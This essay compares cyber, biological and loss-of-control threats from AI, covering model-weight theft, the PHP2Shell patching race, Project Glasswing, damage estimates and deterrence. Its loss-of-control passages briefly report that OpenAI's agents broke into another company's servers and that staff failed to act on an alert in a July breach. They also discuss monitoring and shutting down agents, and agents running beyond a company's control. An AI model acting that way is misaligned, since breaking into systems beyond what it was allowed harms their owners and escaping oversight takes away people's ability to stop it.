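Companies have started to treat the theft of AI models as part of the cyber danger. OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and checkpoint encryption for GPT-6 Astra, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model, and encryption makes a stolen copy useless without the key. Encryption gives less protection against a corrupt employee with the right permissions, or an intruder who reaches the machines running the model, because those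 machines have to decrypt the model to use it.

The size of the weights helps defenders a little. Copying weights as large as Kimi K3's over a 100-megabit connection would take about two and a half days, so a company that monitors outgoing data would have time to notice. A stolen model also falls behind as developers release better ones, and the thief would need a lot of computing power to run many copies. Theft therefore makes most sense for a rich state with a specific use in mind, such as searching for flaws in a rival's military systems. The state groups whose tools Anthropic and Google could identify mostly used commercial models, but a successful theft could stay secret for a long time.

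### American limits on access

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including access by its own foreign employees in the United States. The Office of Senator Warner (2026) says the department cited an undisclosed security concern, which turned out to be a narrow finding about a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

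Both allies and rivals lost access. Straight Arrow reports that the UK's AI Security Institute was among those cut off from Mythos. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders asked the government to lift the order, arguing that defenders needed Anthropic's models and that the models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

Such an order can make renting and distillation harder, but it does not restrict Chinese developers or the use of models that people have already downloaded. A hostile agency may also get past a nationality check by lying about its identity, while an honest British hospital is blocked. The restriction probably slows weaker states with no good developers of their own the most, and only until the next strong open-weight model comes out.

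### States or criminals

Criminals can use most of these routes too. On 27 August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. They did not single out states. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that they gave the warning because AI was making sophisticated abilities cheaper and more accessible to attackers in general. Meserole told Congress that relatively unsophisticated criminals were already using AI to make money, including by selling ransomware it had written.

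Criminals start with less skill than states, so they have more to gain from a model that supplies it. Suppose a state team has a 40 per cent chance of breaking into a certain kind of network, a criminal gang has a 5 per cent chance, and a good model would raise both chances to 50 per cent. The uplift is 10 percentage points for the state and 45 for the gang. The models are also most reliable against small, poorly defended organisations, which suit criminals who want a quick ransom.

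AI can instead favour states when it makes each hacker more productive. With a tenfold increase, a gang of five can do the work of 50 people, and an agency of 500 can do the work of 5,000. But the agency benefits fully only if it has enough worthwhile targets and enough analysts to use what it steals, while a criminal gang needs only victims who will pay.

States keep three advantages that AI cannot easily give a criminal gang. First, they can be patient. Volt Typhoon held some of its footholds for at least five years, and no gang could support itself for that long on access that earned nothing. States also have intelligence from spies and intercepted messages, which they can use to work out which system matters and who runs it. Finally, their hackers rarely face arrest at home, so a state can return to a target after defenders detect it. Some criminals have the same protection because a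 government tolerates them.

These advantages don't come from AI, but they affect what a state can do with it. An agency that has stored encrypted messages for years would gain far more from a broken cipher than a gang with no such archive. Patience and good intelligence also help against well-defended targets that models still fail to enter alone, since a human team can find the first way in and leave the rest to the model. Protection from arrest makes it less risky to use AI agents that are easy to detect, at least when the aim is to steal as much as possible.

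If "most pressing" means most likely to do serious harm soon, the weakest part of the claim is therefore its focus on states rather than criminals. The evidence on skill, price and easy targets suggests that AI will probably add more damaging attacks by criminals than by states. The focus on states is easier to defend for rare operations, such as preparing to disable a rival's infrastructure in a war or reading its secret communications, where a criminal with the same model would lack the motive, the information or the time.

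## How much damage each threat could do

A wartime cyber attack on a rival's infrastructure could do more damage than any other kind of hacking, but nobody has carried one out on a national scale, so estimates have to start from smaller attacks. There is a long record of pandemics, nearly all of them natural, but no record of loss of control.

### NotPetya and the other costly attacks

In June 2017 Russian military intelligence hid destructive code, later called NotPetya, in updates to a tax program used by about 80 per cent of Ukrainian businesses. *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021) describes how the code spread to multinational companies and paralysed 17 of the 76 ports run by the shipping company Maersk. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims had no way to recover the scrambled data. Maersk rebuilt 45,000 computers in ten days, partly by luck. A power cut had disconnected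 its office in Ghana, which preserved the only intact copy of a crucial part of its network.

The damage is usually estimated at $10 billion. Steinberg and colleagues attribute this figure to a White House assessment, but the White House's public statement mentioned only "billions of dollars". Totals based on what companies reported are much lower. An early tally cited by the Council on Foreign Relations came to $1.2 billion, and the costs of eight listed companies in Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva's *Pirates without Borders* (2020) add up to about $1.8 billion.

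Crosignani and colleagues also estimated that these companies' customers lost $7.3 billion in profits, mostly because they had few other suppliers. That brings the total to about $9 billion, but the match with $10 billion may be a coincidence, because the study left out government agencies, hospitals, unlisted companies and every victim in Ukraine or Russia. According to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), the security firm ESET estimated that 80 per cent of the damage was in Ukraine, though ESET may have been counting infected computers, not money. The $10 billion figure is probably the right order of magnitude, and could well be too low.

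WannaCry, which the US and British governments blame on North Korea, spread around the world a month before NotPetya. Both used an attack tool leaked from the NSA. Steinberg and colleagues put WannaCry's losses at about $4 billion but give no source, and other estimates at the time were in the hundreds of millions.

The best figures come from Ukraine's power grid, because electricity companies know which customers lost power. In December 2015 Russian hackers left about 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours, a loss of at most 1.35 million customer-hours. A year later they cut about a fifth of Kyiv's supply for roughly an hour. Even the 2015 attack, the larger of the two, caused a tiny fraction of the loss in a week-long blackout like the one van der Merwe considered.

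Criminals caused some of the largest recent losses. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent British body, estimates that the August 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy about £1.9 billion, including losses at the company's suppliers, with a modelled range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. Computer Weekly links the attack to a loose hacking collective. Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* notes that the true cost could be higher if the attack significantly damaged factory systems.

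On 29 October 2026 unidentified hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. This figure is more precise than most, but it measures money moved from one owner to another rather than the kind of damage NotPetya did by destroying data and stopping production.

### Why the totals disagree

Reuters surveyed 16 technology, insurance and incident response firms about October 2026. Most reported dramatic increases in breaches, many of them between 30 and 100 per cent, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). But the security company Rapid7 saw no rise in severe cases, and two other firms saw no rise at all. These firms also sell help to victims, and many small break-ins can overwhelm them even if none is a disaster.

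Stevenson (2026), in *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge*, reports that a US privacy group counted about 10 per cent fewer data breaches in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but the number of victims named on ransomware gangs' websites rose by around 40 per cent over nine months. A single case can also distort a total. The hackers who broke into Canvas, an education platform, claimed to have data on 275 million people, but public filings confirmed about 18,400.

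National loss figures are even harder to interpret. The German industry association Bitkom put a year's losses from data theft, espionage and sabotage at €211 billion to €271 billion. It gave a range because many companies can no longer tell whether anyone attacked them. Hinton (2026), in *German Cyber Attack Losses Now Come With A Range*, reports that the share of firms certain of a successful attack fell from 87 to 67 per cent. Even the lower figure is about half of GovAI's estimate for cybercrime worldwide. The two organisations must be counting very different things, so their totals are not comparable.

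### Deaths in hospitals

Cyber attacks have probably killed people mainly by disrupting medical care. *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), by the health economists Hannah Neprash, Claire McGlave and Sayeh Nikpay, compared US hospitals before and after ransomware attacks, using records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, the death rate rose by 35 to 41 per cent, from roughly three in a hundred to four. The paper estimated that such attacks killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

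The true number is probably higher, since the estimate leaves out younger patients and people whose ambulances had to go elsewhere. But the estimate is based on a small number of attacks and on comparisons with hospitals that may have differed in other ways. A study of WannaCry's effects on English hospitals found no increase in deaths. It is also hard to prove that an attack contributed to a particular death, although a London hospital trust concluded that a 2024 attack on its blood-testing provider had done so in one patient's case.

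The evidence suggests that cyber attacks killed dozens of people, perhaps hundreds, over a decade. Most of the attackers were criminals, and most of the attacks happened before AI could have helped much.

### How an attack could go beyond the record

An attack could do much more damage if many organisations depended on the same software. NotPetya spread from a single tax program. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, not an attack, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments* (Willard, 2026) reports estimated insured losses of $100 million to $1 billion from a Microsoft 365 outage in November 2026, which had no known attacker. Companies can usually resume work soon after such an outage ends, but an attacker could destroy data and make recovery take weeks. In Halstead and Righetti's worst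 case, an attack would cost about $100 billion, ten times as much as NotPetya.

Insurers rely on most customers not claiming at the same time, so they worry about cyber losses building up. The reinsurer Swiss Re considers an extreme build-up too large for private companies to cover (Hinton, 2026).

Attackers could also hit several services at once, and a single cyber attack can affect physical equipment in hundreds of places. In October 2026, for example, an attack forced French supermarkets to shut down refrigerators in 150 to 200 Intermarché shops and almost 100 Coopérative U outlets. Prosecutors said it had also led to fires, according to Digital Journal's *French supermarket chains say cyberattack forced refrigerator shutdown* (2026).

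Simultaneous failures can do more harm than the same failures spread over a year, because services depend on one another. Water pumps and mobile phone masts need electricity. Hospitals have generators, but these need fuel, and fuel stations need electricity and a way to take payment. If power, communications and payments failed together, repair crews would struggle to travel, talk to each other or buy parts.

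Spies and thieves usually need their victim's systems to keep working, but an attacker in a war might want to damage equipment that takes months to replace, interfere with repairs and attack again. The peacetime record is a poor guide to this danger, since it mostly shows what states chose to do rather than how much damage they could do.

### What the models assume

*Business Blackout* (2015), by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, describes one such attack. Malicious software damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and leaves 93 million people without power. Power returns within a day in some areas but takes weeks in others. The attack costs the US economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version.

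The researchers assumed that the attackers had succeeded and did not estimate how likely hackers were to get into so many power stations unnoticed, which van der Merwe considers the hardest part. The scenario helps insurers check whether they could pay the claims, but the $1 trillion is not a forecast.

In a later Lloyd's scenario, from 2023, an attack on a major payment system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, with a range of $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion depending on severity. Most of this loss comes from assumptions about how long the disruption lasts and how badly it damages trade and confidence. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied a narrower case, in which one of the five most active US banks could receive payments for a day but not send any. On average, the shortage of cash would seriously affect 38 per cent of the banking network. They assumed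 that other banks would keep paying that bank as usual, although in a real crisis many would probably stop.

All of these models measure damage in money. The blackout of August 2003 is a starting point for estimating deaths. Anderson and Bell (2012), in *Lights Out*, estimated that it caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City, where about 8 million people lost power for roughly a day. As a rough estimate, a blackout affecting 100 million people would cause about 1,100 deaths a day at the same rate, or nearly 8,000 in a week. The daily toll would probably rise as fuel, clean water and medicine ran out, but an outage in mild weather might kill fewer people than one in August.

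### What pandemics and biological attacks have done

Disease has killed far more people than any cyber attack, but deliberate and accidental releases account for only a small part of the total.

| Event | Deaths | Reliability of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza pandemic, 1918–1920 | About 50 million | Poor; estimates range from 17 million to 100 million |
| COVID-19, 2020–2021 | About 15 million | Fair; the World Health Organization's estimate of deaths above the normal number |
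| Influenza pandemic, 1977 | About 700,000 | Poor; a laboratory or vaccine trial may have released the virus |
| Japanese germ warfare in China, 1930s and 1940s | Perhaps hundreds of thousands | Very poor; the attacks coincided with war and natural epidemics |
| Anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, Soviet Union, 1979 | At least 66 | Good for a minimum; the authorities hid the cause for years |
| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | 5 | Very good |

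Anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, which is why the last two tolls are so small. The 1977 pandemic is the closest thing to a precedent for a man-made one. The virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950, as if someone had kept it in a freezer, but nobody has established how it got out. The pandemic was fairly mild, and many older people were already immune.

The only attacker to have killed people with biological weapons on a large scale was a state, Japan, which did so through a sustained campaign. The small groups that have tried have killed very few people, and Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks killed nobody. The case for expecting millions of deaths therefore depends on a future attacker making something as contagious as a natural pandemic virus. The existence of such viruses in nature does not show that an attacker could make one.

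There are no comparable figures for loss of control. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, but nobody died, and people stopped them. No one can use past cases to calculate how likely a permanent loss of control is, or how likely it would be to cause extinction. Any estimate is a judgement based on arguments about how AI will develop.

### A worked example

These figures are illustrative, and better evidence could change any of them by a large factor. They compare a cyber disaster much worse than any so far, an engineered pandemic slightly less deadly than the first two years of COVID-19, and human extinction through loss of control.

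| Threat | Chance in a year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year | Chance of at least one in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber disaster | 10% | 500 | 50 | About 27% |
| Engineered pandemic | 0.1% | 10 million | 10,000 | About 0.3% |
| Extinction through loss of control | 0.05% | 8 billion | 4 million | About 0.15% |

For the last column, the chance of at least one event in three years is 1 − (1 − *p*)³, where *p* is the yearly chance.

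Ranking the threats by likelihood gives the opposite order to ranking them by expected deaths. A cyber disaster is by far the most likely to happen before the end of 2029, but it has the lowest expected death toll. At a 10 per cent yearly chance, it would have to kill 100,000 people to match the pandemic's expected toll. At the death rate of the 2003 blackout, 100 million people would have to go without power for about three months to reach that number.

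Counting deaths alone leaves out the main harm from cyber attacks, which is economic. Suppose the cyber disaster also costs $50 billion, which makes an expected loss of $5 billion a year. The pandemic's expected economic loss is still larger. The International Monetary Fund projected that COVID-19 would cost the world economy nearly $14 trillion by 2024, and a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a loss that size makes an expected loss of $14 billion a year.

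Cyber attacks can rank first by financial cost if the comparison includes everyday crime. A one-fifth rise in cybercrime would cost an extra $100 billion a year, seven times the expected cost of the pandemic, though states would cause only part of that increase.

### What survives if the guesses are wrong

The next table shows how the expected deaths change if the guesses are too high or too low by a factor of ten.

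| Threat | Starting figure | Chance or toll wrong tenfold | Both wrong tenfold in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber disaster | 50 | 5 to 500 | 0.5 to 5,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 10,000 | 1,000 to 100,000 | 100 to 1 million |
| Extinction through loss of control | 4 million | 400,000 to 40 million | Unchanged, since the toll is fixed |

If only one guess per threat is wrong, the ranking stays the same. If both are wrong, a pandemic could rank above extinction, and a cyber disaster could rank above a pandemic, though only if the guesses were far too low for cyber and far too high for the pandemic. A cyber disaster ranks below extinction even when every guess is as favourable to cyber as possible.

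The claim that cyber is the most likely of the three also holds up well. If its estimated yearly chance were ten times too high, the true figure would be 1 per cent, still above the other two unless one of those was badly underestimated as well. The starting guesses for the pandemic and extinction are only a factor of two apart, which is too close to rank them by likelihood.

The example also counts the whole risk of each event, not only the part that AI adds, and this error could matter more. If AI were responsible for all of the cyber risk but only one two-hundredth of the pandemic risk, the expected tolls from AI would be equal. That assumption is extreme, but it isn't absurd for mid-2025 models, since the laboratory trial with them found no clear benefit to novices. It becomes harder to defend as models improve. Loss of control needs no such adjustment, because all of that risk comes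 from AI.

### Should a tiny chance of extinction decide the ranking?

Extinction ranks first in expected deaths mainly because it would kill all 8 billion people. Its yearly probability would have to fall to about 1 in 800,000 to match the pandemic's expected deaths, and to about 1 in 160 million to match the cyber disaster's. Nobody can measure probabilities that small, so people disagree about whether to base decisions on them.

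The best argument for counting small risks is that any rule for ignoring them gives bad results. Suppose a government ignores every danger with a yearly chance below one in a million. If it faces 10,000 separate dangers, each with a yearly chance of one in ten million, the chance that at least one occurs in a given year is about one in a thousand, but the government would prepare for none of them. It could also justify ignoring a serious danger by dividing it into enough small ones. Governments already plan for unlikely disasters in other fields. The US nuclear regulator aims to keep the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year.

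Some advocates also count the people who would never be born. Extinction would then be far worse than 8 billion deaths, and an even smaller probability would be enough to rank it as the most pressing danger.

The best argument against this reasoning is that anyone could win a debate by describing a large enough disaster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). An unarmed mugger promises an enormous reward in return for the victim's wallet. The victim doesn't believe him, but a large enough reward, multiplied by even a tiny chance that the mugger is honest, is worth more than the wallet, so the victim should hand it over. In the same way, a person could put any imagined route to extinction at the top of the list of threats, and a government that followed the arithmetic would neglect dangers it understands.

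We can't tell from a few years without a catastrophe whether the yearly chance of one is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 2 million. The historical record also could never include an extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. If the evidence fits both numbers, a ranking by expected deaths only reflects whichever number someone chose at the start.

In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that every theory of how to weigh benefits against their probabilities has an unpleasant consequence. Some theories give up a guaranteed benefit for a tiny chance of a vast one, as the mugger's victim does. Others refuse a vastly larger benefit because its chance of success is very slightly lower. A theory can avoid both only by allowing A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

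The dispute about AI is mainly about probabilities that nobody has measured, rather than tiny ones. A yearly chance of 1 in 2,000 is several times an American's yearly chance of dying in a road accident, and most people think that risk is high enough to justify wearing a seat belt. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent in a decade is higher still, at over 1 per cent a year if spread evenly. People who hold such views are not relying on a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous harm, so critics have to argue that their probabilities are wrong.

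But no one has shown that they are right either. The Federation of American Scientists uses worst cases as stress tests to find where existing systems are least prepared, without trying to decide how much weight those cases deserve. It is sensible to use the extinction figure the same way. A guess of 1 in 2,000 is enough to justify spending money on monitoring AI agents and on ways to shut them down, but it is too weak to show that loss of control is the largest of the four dangers.

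## Whether defence and deterrence hold

How much of this damage happens depends on how well people can defend themselves and on whether states that could attack choose not to.

The offence–defence balance is the cost of attacking compared with the cost of preventing or absorbing the attack. In land warfare, the rule of thumb is that an invader needs three times as many soldiers as the defender. Lohn found no consensus on whether attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, though many people believe they do, and noted that estimates of the cost of an offensive operation differ by a factor of a million. After reviewing nine arguments for each side, Lohn concluded that AI would help attackers in some respects and defenders in others. Judging one contest at a time is easier, and the most important is the race between defenders repairing flaws and attackers exploiting them.

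### One flaw, from discovery to the last machine

An AI model that finds a software flaw helps whoever is using the model. An attacker then needs working attack code and one victim, while a defender has to write a fix, check that it breaks nothing, and get it installed on every affected machine, most of which belong to other people.

Two flaws in PHP, made public in October 2026 as PHP2Shell, show how long repairs can take. PHP, a programming language, powers about 70 per cent of websites, according to Associated Press' *Rush to Patch AI-Discovered Software Vulnerability that Could Impact 70% of Websites* (2026). A security audit had identified one of the flaws in 2024. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that PHP's security team could not agree on a repair. Some options might have broken existing software, and nobody yet knew how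 an intruder could use the flaw to run commands on a server. Work on a fix stalled and restarted for months.

AI ended the delay. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how the security company Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to identify a critical flaw, and how another company, Wiz, found both flaws independently. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that researchers using AI needed two weeks to turn the old bug into working attacks.

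The repair took about two months. PHP's maintainers prepared the fixes in secret while Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, and other companies prepared protections. *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* (Gooding, 2026) describes how leaks disrupted the planned release. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts to exploit the flaws came on 17 October, four days before the fixes. A leak could explain those attempts, but attackers might also have found the flaws themselves, as Wiz did.

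The maintainers released the fixes on 21 October. A published fix shows attackers where to look, and mass exploitation attempts began soon afterwards. By the next day Cloudflare had counted millions. German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attempts, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). The defence also disrupted services, since companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, and Japanese banks went offline too.

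SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* later reported that attackers had successfully exploited the flaws in some cases. Adrian Sanabria, a security analyst, knew of attacks on decoy machines but no real breaches, and thought defenders had "lucked out" so far. The flaws were unusually hard to exploit, the attack code in circulation did not seem to work, and the two firms that reportedly had working code had not released it.

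Some vulnerable machines may never be patched. PHP's developers fixed four recent versions, but Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* lists no official fix for version 8.1 or earlier. PHP also runs the control pages of old routers and office appliances. Sanabria considered these low risk as long as outsiders could not reach them.

A simple model shows which delay matters most. Suppose attackers start *b* days before the fix comes out, and owners then update half of the remaining machines every *h* days. The total exposure of *N* machines, counted in machine-days, is

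exposure = *N* × (*b* + *h* / ln 2)

where ln 2 is about 0.69. Take a million machines, the four days from the PHP case, and an invented ten days for *h*. The total is about 18 million machine-days. Releasing the fix before the attacks began would cut that by about a fifth, whereas getting owners to update twice as fast would cut it by about two-fifths. Another 50,000 machines that never got the fix would add 18 million machine-days in a year, as much as all the others together. AI that writes fixes faster therefore helps less than anything that gets them installed.

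### A head start for defenders

AI companies have tried to help defenders outpace attackers by giving defenders the strongest models first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview under its Project Glasswing programme. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. Cloudflare alone found 400 serious flaws and 1,600 lesser ones. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as Claude Opus 4.6 had helped it find in an earlier version.

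Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers. There the repairs fell far behind.

| Serious flaws in open-source software, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers (some without a prior check) | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

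In early June, Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted 1,596 reported flaws and 97 fixes. The number of fixes is low partly because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, but some maintainers also asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. That figure presumably covers only finished repairs, so the true average will be longer.

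Companies that repaired their own code moved faster than open-source projects. Customers of a new Anthropic security tool used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source software therefore mainly lacks people who can check, write and coordinate fixes.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. OpenAI runs similar programmes, including Trusted Access for Cyber and Patch the Planet, through which Calif found the PHP flaw. The US government has set up a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, for flaws that AI finds. In CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026), Andersen of CISA describes Gold Eagle as a way to handle such reports at a scale older systems could not.

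These programmes give defenders a head start of only months, because open-weight models have recently been about half a year behind the best closed ones. They also help small organisations only indirectly. When a software maker fixes a flaw, a rural water company using that software benefits only if someone there installs the update. Meserole told Congress that small operators in water, energy, health care and local government were particularly exposed.

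### When the repair does the damage

On 17 November 2026 an internal network that the NSA uses for classified messages failed. Jay Clayton, by then the director of national intelligence, blamed the PHP fixes, which had stopped some systems from restarting properly. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that several other sources gave the same explanation. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the disruption lasted three days but did not stop the agency from supporting President Trump's trip to Asia that week.

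The failure came 27 days after PHP's maintainers released the fixes. If Clayton is right, one of the world's most capable cyber agencies was still dealing with the fixes then, and they still caused trouble. However, it is reasonable to leave an internal network until last, because outsiders can't easily reach it.

Other large systems failed the same week. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists a worldwide Microsoft outage on 11 November, a fault that stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours on 13 November, and problems at JPMorgan Chase and Apple. The government and the companies found no evidence that the failures were linked or that hackers caused them. Microsoft traced its outage to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI was not the cause. *Outages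 keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?* (Whittaker, 2026) says big outages are almost never attacks and attributes them to decades of neglected maintenance and investment.

Only the NSA's failure is known to be connected with flaws that AI helped to find. Even there, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reported at the time that nobody had established whether AI or people had found the flaw behind the maintenance. The outages are poor evidence that AI is breaking infrastructure, but they show a risk of rushing updates. Suppose each urgent update has a 1 per cent chance of causing an outage. An organisation that installs ten a year has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one outage, and one that installs a hundred has a 63 per cent chance. On the day the NSA network failed, US authorities were already urging organisations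 to install another urgent fix, for a flaw in the Java programming language that Calif had also found with AI.

*Tipping the Scales*, a CNAS study (Withers, 2025), explains why this favours attackers. An attacker whose tool fails can usually try again and may not care what else the tool breaks, whereas a hospital loses its own systems if an update fails.

### Why defenders may still win in the end

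Schneier is optimistic about the long run because attackers and defenders can both find flaws, but defenders also fix them. Once a fix is everywhere, nobody can use that flaw again. An attacker's discovery is useful only until someone else finds the same flaw. He told Transformer that within about ten years, flaw-finding AI could be part of every compiler, the tool that turns code into a working program. Software makers would then remove most flaws before selling the product. Until then, the danger is that the world still runs on code that nobody has checked this way. Anthropic also warned in May of a period in which people find flaws quickly and repair them slowly.

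Withers doubts that the advantage will pass to defenders so easily, because the most capable AI takes a lot of computing power to run. If a thorough search costs $10,000 for each program, a company with 500 programs must pay $5 million to check them all, while an attacker can pick five and pay $50,000. But defenders can share the cost, since one search by the maker of a popular program protects every customer who installs the fix. Schneier's argument is therefore stronger for widely used software that its maker still maintains than for systems that only a few organisations use.

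Industrial equipment often falls into the second group. The controllers that run pumps, furnaces and electrical substations can stay in service for decades. Installing an update may mean stopping the plant and retesting it, and the manufacturer may no longer exist to supply one. Some older controllers carry out any command they receive without checking who sent it, so no single repair would make them safe. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle to upgrade ageing systems as AI keeps finding serious flaws.

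Owners can still separate old equipment from the internet, watch the computers that control it and keep staff who can run it by hand. Security software saved the heat supply at the Polish plant even though the intruders were already inside. But these measures need money and trained people, which small utilities often lack.

### Defending against pandemics and runaway AI

A vaccine resembles a software fix but takes far longer to deliver. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. Trials and manufacturing took up most of the time in between. AI can speed up the design of a vaccine, but people still have to test it, make it and give it to billions of patients.

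Defence against a pandemic therefore depends heavily on what people can do before a vaccine exists. Early detection is valuable because infections multiply. If cases double every three days, an outbreak noticed nine days sooner has an eighth as many cases. Good masks and clean indoor air work against almost any airborne disease, including one nobody has identified, though masks help only if governments have stocked them in advance. Screening DNA orders could stop some attacks before they start, but it needs nearly every supplier to take part. The MIT test that Amodei cites suggests most suppliers were easy to get past.

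For loss of control, the equivalent defences are monitoring AI agents and shutting them down. Their great advantage over software fixes is that a company running its model in its own data centres can change or stop it there, without waiting for millions of owners to install a fix. The July breach showed that this advantage can be lost when staff don't act on an alert. The company would also lose it if agents kept running on machines it did not control.

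| Threat | Best chance to prevent harm | Best chance to limit it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Fixing flaws and limiting access | Isolating systems and restoring them from copies | Old equipment and small organisations |
| Biological attack | Safeguards on AI and screening of DNA orders | Early detection, masks and vaccines | Slow response once a disease spreads |
| Chemical attack | Control of ingredients and police work | Evacuation and medical treatment | Very little time to treat victims |
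| Loss of control | Training and strict limits on agents | Monitoring and shutdown | Dependence on the company noticing and acting |

Defence fails most often against cyber attacks, because attackers can try many targets every day and don't depend on a supplier for the means of attack, but the damage is usually reversible. Defence after the first failure is weakest against biological weapons, because a contagious disease can spread around the world long before a vaccine is ready, and the deaths it causes are permanent. Loss of control could be worse still, but nobody has had to test the defences against an AI system that could truly resist them.

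### Why states hold back

Defence is only part of what keeps the damage down. Deterrence also matters, meaning that a government does not attack because it expects the attack to fail or the victim to punish it. In a simplified form, an attack looks worthwhile if

chance of success × gain > chance of being blamed × cost of punishment

Espionage passes this test easily. The gain is useful, the government can deny involvement, and the usual punishment is a public accusation, some sanctions or charges against hackers who will never stand trial. Cyber operations are also adjustable. A government can copy data, interrupt a service for an hour or destroy a system permanently, and it can often stop partway through. Lohn cites the idea that cyber is a "pressure release valve" that lets a state respond to a rival without using conventional weapons.

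States have more reason to avoid sabotage that kills people or cripples an economy, because the victim might treat it as an act of war. Volt Typhoon is the clearest case of a state preparing for such an attack without launching it. Its hidden access to American infrastructure would be most valuable in a war over Taiwan, when blackouts or jammed ports could delay American forces. Using it in peacetime would reveal the access and invite retaliation for little benefit.

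The access may already have some value as a threat. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that, at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. China publicly denies responsibility.

Volt Typhoon may have held back because it lacks the ability to cause a long, widespread blackout, which van der Merwe considers extremely difficult. Its restraint therefore doesn't prove that deterrence works. The effort required is another possible explanation. Cyber attacks played only a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and Withers attributes this to the months of planning and thousands of hours of work that a sophisticated attack requires. Russia was already at war with Ukraine, so fear of starting a war can't explain why its cyber attacks did not achieve more.

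States have stronger reasons not to use biological weapons, because an epidemic could reach their own people and no government can adjust or recall it. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling such weapons. But it has no inspectors, unlike the treaty on chemical weapons, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after joining it. The US State Department's 2024 report on arms control compliance assessed that Russia and North Korea had offensive biological programmes, and raised concerns about work in China and Iran. Russia denies the charge. Because the treaty has not stopped every state from keeping the option of using biological weapons, states probably hold back more because of the weapons' drawbacks than because of the ban.

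### Whether AI weakens restraint

Attackers would be less likely to be blamed if it were harder to tell who carried out an attack. Investigators often recognise a group by its tools, servers and habits, and agents built from common parts leave fewer of these clues. The intruders in Taiwan's government networks had combined two publicly available agent frameworks, and the digital ministry did not identify the intruders. By contrast, the QTFY contractors ran their own systems for years, and US authorities eventually identified their employer.

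Identifying an attacker also depends on which model the attacker uses. Anthropic could watch the GTG-1002 operators because they were its customers, so their use of AI helped to expose them. Lee argues that switching to Chinese models removes this source of evidence. Governments would still have spies, intercepted messages and their knowledge of who stood to gain. These would probably be enough to identify the attacker after a major strike during a crisis, though perhaps not within hours.

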